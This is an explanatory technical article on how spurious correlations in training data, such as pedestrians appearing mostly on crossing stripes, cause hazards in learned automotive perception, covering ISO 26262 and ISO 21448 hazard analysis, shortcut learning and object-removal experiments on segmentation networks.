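# Data-driven hazards in automotive perception: how spurious correlations in training data lead to dangerous failures, and how hazard lists are built for them

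## Learned perception in cars and how hazards are normally analysed

Automotive perception is the part of a car's hardware and software that turns sensor signals into a description of the road ahead, including where other vehicles and people are, where the lane runs, and which signs apply. Neural networks now do much of this work. Engineers train such a network on recorded examples until its answers match the labels people gave, instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. The trained network can run exactly as built and still contribute to a collision because of something it learned from the recordings.

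An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Suppose that one stops for people on marked crossings but misses some of the people who cross elsewhere. A garage finds that the lens is clean and that the brakes and computer work correctly. The system misses these people because nearly all the pedestrians in its training recordings were walking over white stripes, and the network came to rely on the stripes as well as on the person. Dangerous vehicle behaviour that comes from what a network learned from its training data, rather than from a malfunction, is a data-driven hazard.

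### From sensors to a picture of the road

Cameras supply most of the detail. They are cheap and robust, and they suit roads designed for human vision. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that they do poorly in low light and in scenes that mix glare with deep shadow. Software can also estimate distances from camera images, but with limited accuracy beyond short range. Radar emits radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the distance and relative speed of objects. Lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. Many cars fuse the outputs of more than one type of sensor so that each can compensate for the weaknesses of the others.

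Networks perform several tasks on these signals. *Detection* produces a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Software discards detections whose score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also loses more real objects. *Segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel, which marks out the drivable surface and the lane lines. *Depth estimation* gives the distance to each point in the scene, which lidar measures directly but a network using a single camera has to infer.

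When a detector reports an object that does not exist (a false positive), an AEB system can brake unnecessarily, which risks a rear-end collision. If the detector fails to report a real object (a false negative, or miss), the car can keep driving towards a person. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

Together the outputs form what engineers call a world model. Molloy and McDermid observe that the software that decides on speed and steering has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against. If the model is wrong, a decision that follows logically from it can therefore be dangerous.

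### Training data and test data

Most perception networks learn by supervised training. People go through the recorded images, draw a box around each object and attach a class to it. The network is a mathematical function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. For each image $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, a loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and training changes $\theta$ in many small steps to bring down the average loss over all $n$ examples:

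$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

No term in this expression stands for legs, heads or the shape of a body. The examples are the only specification of what a pedestrian is, and they are incomplete, since no fleet can record every possible scene. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists several ways this leads to errors. Annotators leave out boxes or mislabel them. The recordings have gaps. Training tends to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases. A network can also depend on a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold on the road. The report's example is an image classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear.

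Developers test the trained network on labelled examples that they kept out of training. They often split one collection at random into training and test data. They run the network on the test images, count how many of the labelled pedestrians it marks with a box in roughly the right place, and compute the miss rate. Because the network was not trained on these images, a low miss rate is evidence that it did more than memorise its training set.

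That evidence applies only to conditions like those in which the data was recorded. If one fleet's drives are split at random, the training and test sets share the same cities, cameras, weather and pedestrian habits. In the AEB example, the test pedestrians also walk over stripes, so the measured miss rate is low. Even between known conditions, results do not necessarily carry over. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test, for learned lidar detection, of whether a threshold selected on recordings from one condition still meets its performance target on recordings from another.

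### Hazard, cause, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) sets out the usual definitions, which come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, first published in 2011. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to people's health, so a dented door does not count. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about.

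In the AEB example, the hazard is that the car does not brake for a person in its path. The harm is that person's injury, and the risk depends on how often the car meets someone in that position and how fast it is travelling. The cause could be a severed camera cable, a programming error in the brake controller, or a network that relies on stripes. Molloy and McDermid organise their method around this distinction between hazards and their causes. They take the vehicle-level hazards as already known and analyse the perception system to find what could cause them.

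"Data-driven hazard" therefore refers to a kind of cause. The vehicle-level hazard is often familiar, but the way it comes about is new. Engineers had "car fails to brake for pedestrian" on their lists, for example, before any car contained a neural network.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues for further separating the causes of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the open road, where no developer can foresee every situation, and would affect a hand-written program just as much. Some is specific to learned systems and comes from the dataset's labels, the proportions of its classes and how much of the world it covers. For example, a load with an unforeseen shape lying in the lane is a problem for any system, whereas missing stripes at a crossing are a problem only for a system that learned from recordings in which stripes and pedestrians appeared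 together.

### Risk assessment under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires a vehicle-level hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers first define the *item*, the function under study, including its normal behaviour, limits and interfaces. They then list the ways it could malfunction and consider each malfunction in different driving situations. A combination of malfunction and situation that could cause harm is a *hazardous event*. For example, a failure of the brakes to respond is a hazardous event at 50 km/h with someone in the road, but not in a parked car on level ground.

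Each hazardous event then receives three ratings, which Schildbach describes as follows:

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
- Exposure (E) states how often the driving situation occurs, from E0, almost never, to E4, very frequently.
- Controllability (C) states how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

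A fixed table converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), and adding the ratings gives the same result. If none of them is zero, S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, gives "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough. QM is not an ASIL, according to the vocabulary of the standard's second edition (ISO, 2018).

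Suppose analysts rate "no braking for a pedestrian" at S3, E3 and C2, choosing C2 because an attentive driver can usually still brake. The sum is 8, so the event gets ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, which raises the same event to ASIL C. Schildbach expects this shift in automated vehicles generally. For more familiar functions, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, the loss of a front or rear camera view as ASIL B, and the failure of the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A.

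For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers derive a *safety goal*, such as "the system shall brake for a pedestrian in the vehicle's path". The goal and every requirement derived from it inherit the event's ASIL. This level determines how rigorous the later work must be, including the choice of test methods, the documentation and the software architecture. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation after an error for ASIL C software, and for ASIL D it adds independent parallel redundancy. The level also sets the permissible rate of random hardware failures, which Schildbach gives as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C.

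The table lookup is mechanical, but the ratings that go into it are matters of judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force. The cases differ only in the situation (road layout, visibility, speeds, who is nearby), and the ratings change with it. Two safety engineers independently reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. That figure probably overstates how consistent such ratings are, since the reviewers had first calibrated on shared examples and were checking ratings that a workshop had already produced. Wu and colleagues also gave the task to nine large language models. The models often wrote plausible hazard descriptions, but the best scored only 0.261 out of 1 on assigning the ASIL (by macro-F1, a measure that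 weights rare and common classes equally), and controllability was a major source of error.

### Methods for finding hazards and causes

HARA starts from a list of hazards, and the later design work needs a list of their causes. Engineers use four established methods to build these lists.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through the components one at a time, list each way a component can fail, and trace the effect on the system and then on the car. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes FMEA as a forward search that begins with the failure of a single component. In an AEB system, that failure might be a cracked lens or a loose connector.

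A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. Analysts start with the unwanted event at the top, such as "car does not brake for pedestrian", and work down through the events that could cause it. They join these events with OR where any one is enough and with AND where several must occur together. Given probabilities for the events at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top. For example, if the camera and the radar miss an object independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, both miss it with probability $pq$.

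The chemical industry developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) to examine flows through pipework. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than" to each parameter of a system to identify ways it could depart from the design intent. Molloy and McDermid note that the method adapts well to computers, where data flows instead of liquid. For the parameter "pedestrian position", "no" could mean that the system never reports a pedestrian, and "late" that it reports one too late for the car to brake.

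*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and look for commands that would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime. They then work out what could cause each of these errors, such as feedback that omits a pedestrian.

Large analyses combine the methods. In the scheme of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, HAZOP and the first step of STPA produce the list of vehicle-level hazards, the risk assessment assigns an ASIL to the safety goals, and analysts use FMEA and the second step of STPA to look for causes. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) sets out 5 vehicle-level safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones for a single function,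 keeping a car in the middle of its lane.

### Safety of the intended functionality

ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), meaning the risk from a system that works as designed but not well enough. ISO (2022) keeps the older definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a car with no fault can still present a hazard. The standard applies to emergency intervention systems such as AEB and to driving automation from level 1, where the system assists with either steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without a human. ISO lists ISO 21448 for revision, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records a working draft for ISO 26262 whose comment period closed in March 2026.

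A SOTIF analysis relies mainly on two terms. A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming that can lead to dangerous behaviour without any fault. It may lie in the specification, such as requirements that omit an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor whose range is too short. A *triggering condition* is a specific circumstance on the road that brings the insufficiency out. A car can have an insufficiency for years without incident if it never meets the triggering condition. In ISO's example, an AEB system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led to it is the triggering condition.

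Developers search for triggering conditions across the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions it is specified for, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe how the standard sorts scenarios within the ODD by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. To reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, developers improve the function or restrict its use, then test it against acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they continue to monitor it in the field after release.

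Which standard applies depends on the root cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns failing sensor hardware, lost calibration and software crashes mainly to ISO 26262, and external disturbances, such as multipath radar reflections, to ISO 21448. Some cases involve both kinds of cause. A cracked lens is a hardware fault, but the moisture that then condenses behind it comes from the weather. A low rating under one standard also does not establish that the risk is low under the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module with a QM rating can still miss objects under particular conditions while its hardware works perfectly.

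ISO 21448 explicitly covers learned perception, since ISO's table of causes includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. Patel and colleagues also count bias in training data among the sources of performance insufficiencies. The network's reliance on stripes is a functional insufficiency of the AEB system, and a person stepping into the road where there are no stripes is the triggering condition. The insufficiency comes from the correlation between stripes and pedestrians in the recordings, which existed before the car was driven.

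## How a correlation in the data becomes a rule in the network

The braking system that misses people away from marked crossings learned to rely on the stripes during training, without any engineer writing that rule. The training worked correctly. It adjusts the network to make the average error small, and relying on the stripes made that error smaller on the training recordings.

### Training keeps whatever predicts the label

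Engineers call the average training loss $L(\theta)$ the *empirical risk*, and they call the search for the $\theta$ that makes it smallest *empirical risk minimisation*:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(\theta).$$

The recordings are a sample of everything the same cameras would record on the same streets, which is called the *training distribution*. With enough recordings, a network that minimises the average loss over them comes close to minimising the expected loss over the training distribution.

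The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of the label given everything in the image. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the view of a body and $C$ the presence of a crossing. A network that uses only the body can at best reach a loss of $H(Y\mid B)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing $B$. If it uses the crossing as well, the loss can fall by

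$$I(Y;C\mid B)=H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,C)\;\ge\;0.$$

This quantity is zero only when the crossing adds no information about the label beyond what the body already gives. The formula does not depend on why $C$ and $Y$ are linked. A crossing merely tends to be near a pedestrian, but it reduces the loss in the same way as the body that makes the label "pedestrian" correct.

Setpal and Liu (2026) show in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that ordinary cross-entropy also fails to distinguish object from background in an image classifier. In the common ResNet-50 design, the score for a class is a sum of contributions from patches of the image. They split this sum into object patches and background patches, and the two terms have the same form, so cross-entropy cannot treat them differently. They tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark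 whose training photographs mostly show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. On average, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score. Accuracy was 98% on the usual pairings but 41% when the backgrounds were swapped, which is worse than guessing between the two classes.

### A half-hidden pedestrian in numbers

Suppose a detector examines candidate regions of an image, and one region in five contains a pedestrian, so the prior odds of a pedestrian are 1:4. Some regions show only weak signs of a body, as when a person is distant, in shadow or partly behind a parked car. Such signs are five times as common in regions with a pedestrian as in regions without one, so they multiply the odds by 5.

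In the training data, a crossing is present for 90% of pedestrians and 10% of non-pedestrians. Its presence multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1=9$, and its absence multiplies them by $0.1/0.9=1/9$. Assume also that the cues are independent within each class, meaning that a crossing is just as likely to accompany a weak view as a clear one. The factors can then simply be multiplied:

$$\text{on a crossing: }\tfrac14\cdot5\cdot9=\tfrac{45}{4},\qquad \text{off it: }\tfrac14\cdot5\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac{5}{36},\qquad \text{crossing ignored: }\tfrac14\cdot5=\tfrac54.$$

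These correspond to probabilities of 0.92, 0.12 and 0.56. With a reporting threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a faint figure on the stripes but discards an identical one away from them. A detector that did not use the crossing as evidence would report both.

Now suppose 20% of pedestrians appear in weak views, and the detector always finds the ones in clear views. On the usual test set it misses only people who are in a weak view and off a crossing, so the miss rate is $0.2\times0.1=2\%$. On roads without crossings, with the same network and camera and pedestrians who look the same, it misses everyone in a weak view, so the miss rate is 20%.

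Counting cases shows why training produces this rule. Of 10,000 candidate regions, 2,000 are pedestrians, and 400 of those (20%) are in weak views. The factor of 5 means that only 4% of the other 8,000 regions look equally like a weak view of a body. That is 320 regions, such as signposts and bins in poor light.

| Weak views | Pedestrians | Other things | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
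| On a crossing | 360 | 32 | 0.92 |
| Off a crossing | 40 | 288 | 0.12 |
| All | 400 | 320 | 0.56 |

A detector that uses the crossing makes 40 misses and 32 false alarms, 72 errors in all. One that ignores it reports a person in all 720 weak views, with no misses but 320 false alarms. Using the crossing also lowers the best achievable cross-entropy on the weak views from 0.99 to 0.47 bits per view. The rule that misses people away from crossings is therefore optimal for the training distribution. Recording ten times as much of the same traffic would multiply every count in the table by ten and leave the probabilities unchanged.

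"Optimal" here assumes that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Away from a crossing, the odds against a pedestrian are 36 to 5, so reporting a pedestrian becomes the better choice once a miss is more than 7.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, trace the gap between training and safety goals to two meanings of risk. Safety engineers commonly multiply exposure by severity. Empirical risk minimisation accounts for exposure, because frequent situations supply more examples, but a standard loss weights every example equally. Severity is included only if engineers add it, by weighting the loss or changing how often they sample each kind of case.

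### Average error and worst-group error

The usual test set already contains the evidence against this detector. Of its 2,000 pedestrians, 1,800 are on crossings and the detector finds all of them. It misses 40 of the other 200, which is 20%. If slice $g$ holds a share $\pi_g$ of the pedestrians and has miss rate $e_g$, the two summaries are

$$\text{average}=\sum_g \pi_g e_g = 0.9\cdot0\%+0.1\cdot20\%=2\%,\qquad \text{worst group}=\max_g e_g=20\%.$$

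A slice can raise the average miss rate by no more than its share of the data. If a slice contained 1% of pedestrians and the detector missed all of them, the average miss rate would rise by at most one percentage point, which a developer could easily recover elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues warn that average metrics leave insufficiencies undetected for this reason, especially when the test set consists mainly of common cases. They add that standard metrics give a distant object the same weight as one just ahead of the car.

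How informative the worst-group error is depends on how the test data is sliced. The 20% can appear in a report only if somebody thought of crossings and recorded, for each test pedestrian, whether there was one.

### Several rules, one test score

In the weak-view example, a predictor must use the crossing to reach the lowest possible test error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a *structural* failure, because good test performance conflicts directly with the desired behaviour. The problem is different in clear views, where the head, trunk and legs are all visible and the body alone is enough to identify a pedestrian. A network that uses only the body can then score as well as one that also relies partly on the stripes, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

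D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many predictors that have nearly equal test error but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. Accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies gave different predictions for 16% of the standard images but 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in varied settings and poses.

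These figures show that behaviour outside the training distribution can vary, but not that reliance on shortcuts does, because pixelation is not a context cue. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the language model BERT with different seeds and measured how strongly its judgements of sentence similarity correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models with similar test scores. Abrecht and colleagues argue that in driving, too, two perception networks with the same performance may have entirely different weaknesses. A developer who retrains a detector and gets the same miss rate therefore cannot assume that the detector depends on the stripes to the same degree as before.

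*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically. Its example is a small network trained to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. The network learned to judge by location. Tests on pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

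Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case in which a visual cue shifted the prior odds, as the stripes do in the pedestrian example. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

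### Why the simpler cue often wins

When several rules fit the data, which one the network learns depends on the *inductive bias* of the training procedure, meaning everything about it that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser as its sources. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons example. Cross-entropy, a loss function, does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor has brought the loss down.

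Training tends to find simple functions before complex ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out one mechanism for this in linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. After training time $t$, the remaining error along feature $i$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is larger for features that large clusters of examples share. If $\lambda$ were four times as large for stripes as for bodies, the error along the stripe feature would fall to a sixteenth of its initial value by the time the error along the body feature had halved.

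Earlier accounts attributed much of shortcut learning to max-margin bias, the tendency of training to push the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still influence the output when the margin is controlled, provided the examples within each cluster vary enough. In real image collections, they found that shortcut features predicted the label less well than core features but were more "available" to the network.

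*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for which feature a simplified network learns faster at the start. The spurious one leads if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With $\alpha=0.9$, as for the crossings, the stripes lead if their signal is more than 1.25 times as strong as that of the body. A lead at the start need not last. In experiments with handwritten digits whose colour went along with the label, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks picked up the colour quickly and that the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Randomness in the data could, however, preserve the dominance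 of the colour.

Recent work also disputes the idea that simplicity bias always does harm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two standard optimisers on artificial data and found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while Adam made more use of the complex core features. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added to each handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. This time SGD relied mainly on the core feature, the digit, while Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that learns strong and weak features at the same rate, relied mainly on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD. Simplicity bias favours the stronger signal, which may be the core feature or the spurious one, so a team that switches optimiser may change what its detector relies on even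 if the recordings stay the same.

Even a core cue that fully determines the label, apart from noise, does not guarantee that a network will ignore its surroundings. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression on inputs with a core part $x$ and a spurious part $y$, where the label $g$ depends only on $x$ and noise. To measure reliance on $y$, they swap in an unrelated core part $\tilde x$, as if putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and compute

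$$\mathcal{C}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,y),\,g\big).$$

With no penalty on large weights, the expected value of $\mathcal{C}$ is zero. Developers usually add one because it often lowers the test error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that minimises the test error lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising with the penalty. In this setting, tuning a model on ordinary test data therefore makes it rely on the background to some extent.

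### What more data changes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when more data will remove a shortcut. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ costs

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions require. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple rule wins. As $N$ grows, prediction matters more.

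Whether more data helps depends on which rule predicts best. If the core rule is complex but more accurate than the shortcut, the learner switches to it beyond some dataset size $N$. If a rule that includes context is the most accurate, more data eventually pushes the learner towards that rule instead. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on digits with informative colours and watermarks. They found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted dataset sizes and those at which networks switched cues. Their theory assumes that the rules use entirely separate features, whereas real networks blend them and shift gradually.

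The weak views of pedestrians belong to the second case. The body and the crossing together predict a pedestrian better than the body alone, so training on more recordings from the same streets does not push the network to ignore the crossing. Very large datasets have not removed such cues in practice either. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on a vast number of captioned images, tends to label pictures containing railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object shown is something else.

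The rule depends on the proportions in the data. If the prior odds stay at 1:4 and a share $q$ of the recorded pedestrians are away from crossings, a weak view away from a crossing passes the 0.5 threshold when $\tfrac14\cdot5\cdot q/0.9>1$, which requires $q$ above 72%. The share in the original data was 10%, so if a few drives on roads without crossings were added, the optimal rule would still discard the same people.

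### Useful context and hazardous context

Context can still help a network recognise objects. In the example, the crossing cue removed 288 of 320 false alarms, each of which could have made the car brake for a signpost with another car close behind. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a "spurious correlation". In one of their examples, CLIP mistakes a tightly cropped picture of a car for a plug but recognises the car in the full image. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier that saw only the objects got wrong.

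Janouskova and colleagues find that suppressing the background improves results on unusual backgrounds but lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Keeping the background can also cause errors. CLIP identifies an apple with 99% confidence from a crop but labels it a tennis ball when given the whole scene. People use context too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they react faster to objects in expected places. But people's judgements suffer much less than a network's when the expected context is missing.

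Whether the link between crossings and pedestrians is spurious depends on where the car will drive. The link is real on the streets where the fleet recorded it, and a detector used only on those streets would be right, on average, to rely on it. For a safety analysis, a context cue becomes a hazard when the link can break somewhere inside the operational design domain (ODD) and an error there could cause severe harm.

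A shuttle on a fenced route, where people can reach the lane only at marked crossings, does not meet the first condition. A network that recognises buses partly by bus stops may call a bus elsewhere a truck, but the car has to avoid hitting either, so the second condition is usually not met. Abrecht and colleagues similarly rate mistaking a person for road surface as more critical than mistaking a bus for a truck. The stripes meet both conditions in an ordinary city ODD, which includes roads without crossings. On those roads, the car may have had no reason to slow down and the driver may not expect anyone to step out, so the emergency brake can fail when it is most needed.

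### Correlation, under-representation and wrong labels

These failures can come from bias, poor coverage or poor label quality, and each cause needs a different correction. Developers often describe all three as "biased data", but Abrecht and colleagues list them as separate concerns.

A *correlation* depends on proportions rather than on the number of examples. With a million recorded pedestrians, 100,000 would be away from crossings, but the absence of stripes would still divide the odds of a pedestrian by 9. *Under-representation* means that there are too few examples of something for the network to learn what it looks like. For example, a detector may miss wheelchair users against any background because its training data contains so few.

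The distinction matters when engineers search for gaps by looking for rare data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero. By that definition, a pedestrian away from a crossing is not a corner case, because one in ten recorded pedestrians is. The paper also observes that a known object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and poses no special difficulty if it does not. Engineers therefore need to know what the network relies on, as well as how rare a case is, to judge whether the network will find it difficult.

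Scarcity can also create correlations. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the few examples of a rare class often come from similar surroundings, which makes the background look like a more reliable cue than it is. The researchers trained one classifier on a balanced set of 100 classes and another on a version with some classes cut to a handful of images, then compared heat maps of the image regions that drove each prediction. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones. Agreement with the balanced model measures shortcut use only indirectly, but the result is consistent with examples such as a rare "speedboat" class that the network recognised largely by the sea. If all the wheelchair users in a fleet's recordings came from outside one hospital, a detector could have too few examples to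 learn from and also learn to associate wheelchair users with that background.

*Wrong labels* give the network wrong answers to learn from. Suppose annotators overlooked the half-hidden people away from crossings and drew no boxes around them. Training would then teach the network that such figures are background, however many of them the recordings contained. The test labels would probably have the same gaps, because the same annotators worked under the same instructions. In the numerical example, the 40 people the detector misses would not be labelled as pedestrians in the test data, so the measured miss rate would drop from 2% to zero.

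## Surroundings, position and appearance as false cues in images

The braking system that relies on crossing stripes is an invented example, including its proportions, but researchers have found the same kind of reliance in real networks, mostly by changing one part of an image and checking how the output changes. The evidence is strongest for an object's surroundings and its position in the image. Pedestrian detectors also miss some groups of people more often than others, but it is harder to tell whether a false cue is the cause.

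### Roads without cars

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, gave an early demonstration for segmentation. They took photographs from ADE20k, a collection of everyday scenes with 140 labelled classes, and removed one object at a time. Their software used the outlines in the labels to blank out each object plus a small margin, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible background (*inpainting*). They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because the inpainting network struggled with larger holes. They then ran the segmentation network UPerNet on both versions of each photograph. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it can serve as a general test for correlations that nobody has listed.

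To score a class, they used *intersection over union* (IoU): the area where the predicted region and the true region overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A perfect match scores 1. For a class $c_i$ and a removed object of class $c_j$, they then computed

$$AR(c_i,c_j)=\frac{\text{number of images in which }\;|\Delta \mathrm{IoU}_{c_i c_j}|\ge\alpha}{\text{number of images that contain both } c_i \text{ and } c_j},$$

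where $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}_{c_i c_j}$ is the change in the IoU of $c_i$ when $c_j$ disappears and $\alpha$ is a threshold for a change that counts.

Removing a car affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of images and that of the sidewalk in 22%. After the car was removed from one photograph, the network marked a sidewalk where there was none. Some of the other links were harmless. For example, removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of images, but an empty pot does look like a bin. The link between cars and roads is more dangerous. Cars mostly stand on the road, so they help the network tell road from sidewalk in the training images, but a self-driving car also has to tell them apart when the street is empty.

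Because the formula uses the absolute change, it also counts images in which the removal helped. Removing a lamp, for example, improved the segmentation of ceiling lights. Unedited photographs give a clearer picture of the harm. Shetty and colleagues split 407 validation images into 258 with cars and 149 without, and compared the original network with one that they had retrained on additional images with objects removed:

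| IoU on unedited photographs | Road, cars present | Road, no cars | Sidewalk, cars present | Sidewalk, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Retrained network | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The editing itself might explain the removal results, since inpainting can leave blurred or repeated texture and the network might react to that rather than to the missing car. Shetty and colleagues respond that most removals left most other classes unaffected, whereas artefacts should have disturbed the segmentation whatever the object was. As a control, they also left the car in place and inpainted an area of the same shape, mirrored to the other side of the image. The output was virtually identical to the output for the original photograph.

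The control is persuasive but small, since they show it on example images and give no count. The mirrored patch may also land on a surface that is easier to classify than the road beside the car. The unedited photographs avoid the problem of artefacts, but scenes without cars may include more footpaths and country lanes, which could be harder to segment for other reasons. Because the two tests have different flaws but agree on the result, reliance on cars is the most likely explanation.

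Retraining on the edited images cut sensitivity to car removal from 21% to 9% for roads and from 22% to 14% for sidewalks. The sidewalk score in scenes without cars rose from 0.40 to 0.46, still well below the 0.65 in scenes with cars. Either some reliance on cars remained or scenes without them are harder anyway.

Another experiment links this reliance to the training data. Shetty and colleagues trained a network on three classes, car, road and sidewalk, and tested it on images that contained only one of them. The network scored 0.67 when trained on about 5,000 images of all sorts, but 0.52 when trained on only the 3,300 or so in which at least two of the classes appeared together. The smaller number of images could account for part of the drop, but adding versions of the same 3,300 images with objects removed brought the score back to 0.65 without adding any new scenes.

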